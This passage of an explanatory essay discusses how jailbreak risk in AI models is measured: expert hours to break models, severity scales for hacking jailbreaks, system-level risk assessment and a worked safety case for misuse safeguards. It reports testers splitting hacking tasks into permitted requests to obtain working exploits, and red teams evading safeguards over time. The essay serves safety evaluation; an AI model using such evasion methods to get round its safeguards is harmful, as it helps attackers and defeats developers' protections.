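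The testers' skill matters too. Bounty hunters achieved less in a thousand hours of work than the institute's team did in hours or days. Counting human hours also leaves out automated testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the same team sending a model thousands of automated prompts.

A single result for each model would be weak evidence even if the task and team were the same. If successes come at a steady rate, T hours without one imply an average of at least T/3 hours per success, at 95% confidence. The 74 hours without a success on Fable 5.1 therefore imply an average of at least about 25 hours. The one success on GPT-5.5, after six hours, is compatible with an average anywhere from under 2 hours to about 240. Both models could thus take 100 hours to break on average.

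Comparisons between models are most informative when one team attacks each model in the same way for the same kind of request, as in the institute's 40-fold figure. Some developers still report only rates. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The increase is evidence of progress on those jailbreaks, but it does not show how long an expert would need to find a new one.

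An expert also has to spend this time only once. If somebody spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, that works out to about 25 seconds of expert time per user.

### What does the attacker gain?

A jailbreak matters less if its output is freely available elsewhere. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls within three weeks.

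Anthropic proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise the four scores determine a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

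Because severity is measured against existing tools, it depends on the date. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it just before then would have been severe, but today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would score 0.

This method is sensible for judging a single jailbreak but poor for judging the combined danger from all models. If several companies release similar models, each can point out that its rivals' models give the same help, so no jailbreak scores highly even though attackers have gained a lot. The developer also has an interest in the result. In 10 of the 11 possible breaks that Trajectory Labs reported for Fable 5.1, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic permits. Four of those ended in a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects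 weaker models could do about as well alone, but the system card reports no test of this.

### From one attack to a whole system

In the Dagstuhl report by Günnemann and colleagues, a working group proposes that a company building a product on a language model start its risk assessment from the possible damage. The company first lists what it must not lose, such as customer records, and what a loss would cost. It then looks for weaknesses in the system, not only jailbreaks, that could lead to that loss, and considers who might exploit them, from foreign governments to careless employees. Finally, it scores each scenario by combining likelihood and severity. Starting with the damage keeps a team from spending its time on a model's most striking failures when they threaten nothing of value.

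The group recommends looking at the scores in two ways. One considers only the easiest path for an attacker, and the other adds up all the paths. Suppose an email assistant has one weakness with a 10% chance of causing a leak this year and four others with 8% each. If they are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.90 × 0.92⁴ ≈ 36%

Removing the worst weakness lowers the risk on the easiest path from 10% to 8%, but the total risk is still 28%. A company that looked only at the easiest path would greatly underestimate its risk. The total may stay above 28%, because an attacker who finds one path closed can try another.

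Another group at the seminar wants to give users a label they can understand, similar to existing certificates for wireless devices and cars. Its process has three steps:

1. Define the system's tasks and the harms that could result.
2. Measure the probability that users meet those harms, for example with simulated users who resemble the real ones, and award a badge.
3. Update the certificate as the system and its surroundings change.

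Both proposals are outlines that the groups have not yet tried on a real product. Simulated users are a reasonable way to measure accidental harm, but a badge for "prompt injection protection", the group's own example, would require testing with adaptive attackers. Step 3 is also harder for a model than for a car, because a provider can change a model overnight without telling anyone.

### The case for a set of safeguards

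A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers divide a broad claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help a beginner cause large-scale harm.

Their developer pays a red team, a group of people who attack the system on its behalf, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each person gets answered over time, and scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Account bans count as extra time. The developer then estimates the yearly harm as

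R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards lower p(t) by making people spend part of their time evading them. The risk added by the assistant is R with the assistant minus R without it.

The next table uses invented numbers. It assumes that evading the safeguards takes two months.

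| Time a person will spend | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI, no safeguards | Success with AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| **Expected successes in 100 attempts** | | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.44 |

The assistant adds 0.81 successes without safeguards and 0.30 with them. The safeguards stop people who give up quickly but do little against someone who can spend a year trying.

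The argument also has to hold after release, when many more people look for jailbreaks. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper therefore keeps the red team working and promises to fix or restrict the assistant within a month of a warning. In their simulation, the risk crossed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because people take a long time to cause the harm.

The main objection is that many of the probabilities rest on judgement. The example lists only "Expert assessment" as evidence for several claims, including that the test requests are representative and that the model's parameters are cautious. Testing an assistant cannot show how many people would spend a year on such an attempt. If their share in the table were 20% instead of 10%, with 30% willing to spend three months, the added risk with safeguards would double to 0.60. If the limit were 0.5, the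 developer's decision would depend entirely on that guess.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that it is usually better than none. Cautious guesses would help, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. Their defence is convincing if the developer publishes the range of results instead of a single number. Critics can then dispute a particular assumption, such as the share of patient attackers, which they could not do if told only that the risk is low. Anthropic published a real argument of this kind in May 2025, with early results from a trial of how much a jailbroken model helped people.

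The evidence on effort is stronger than the evidence on motives. If a skilled red team needs weeks to evade the safeguards, a beginner working alone will probably need longer. But a beginner who finds a working jailbreak online needs hardly any time, which is why the promise to respond within a month matters so much. That promise offers little protection when a few answers are enough to cause the harm within days, a case Clymer and colleagues leave unsolved.
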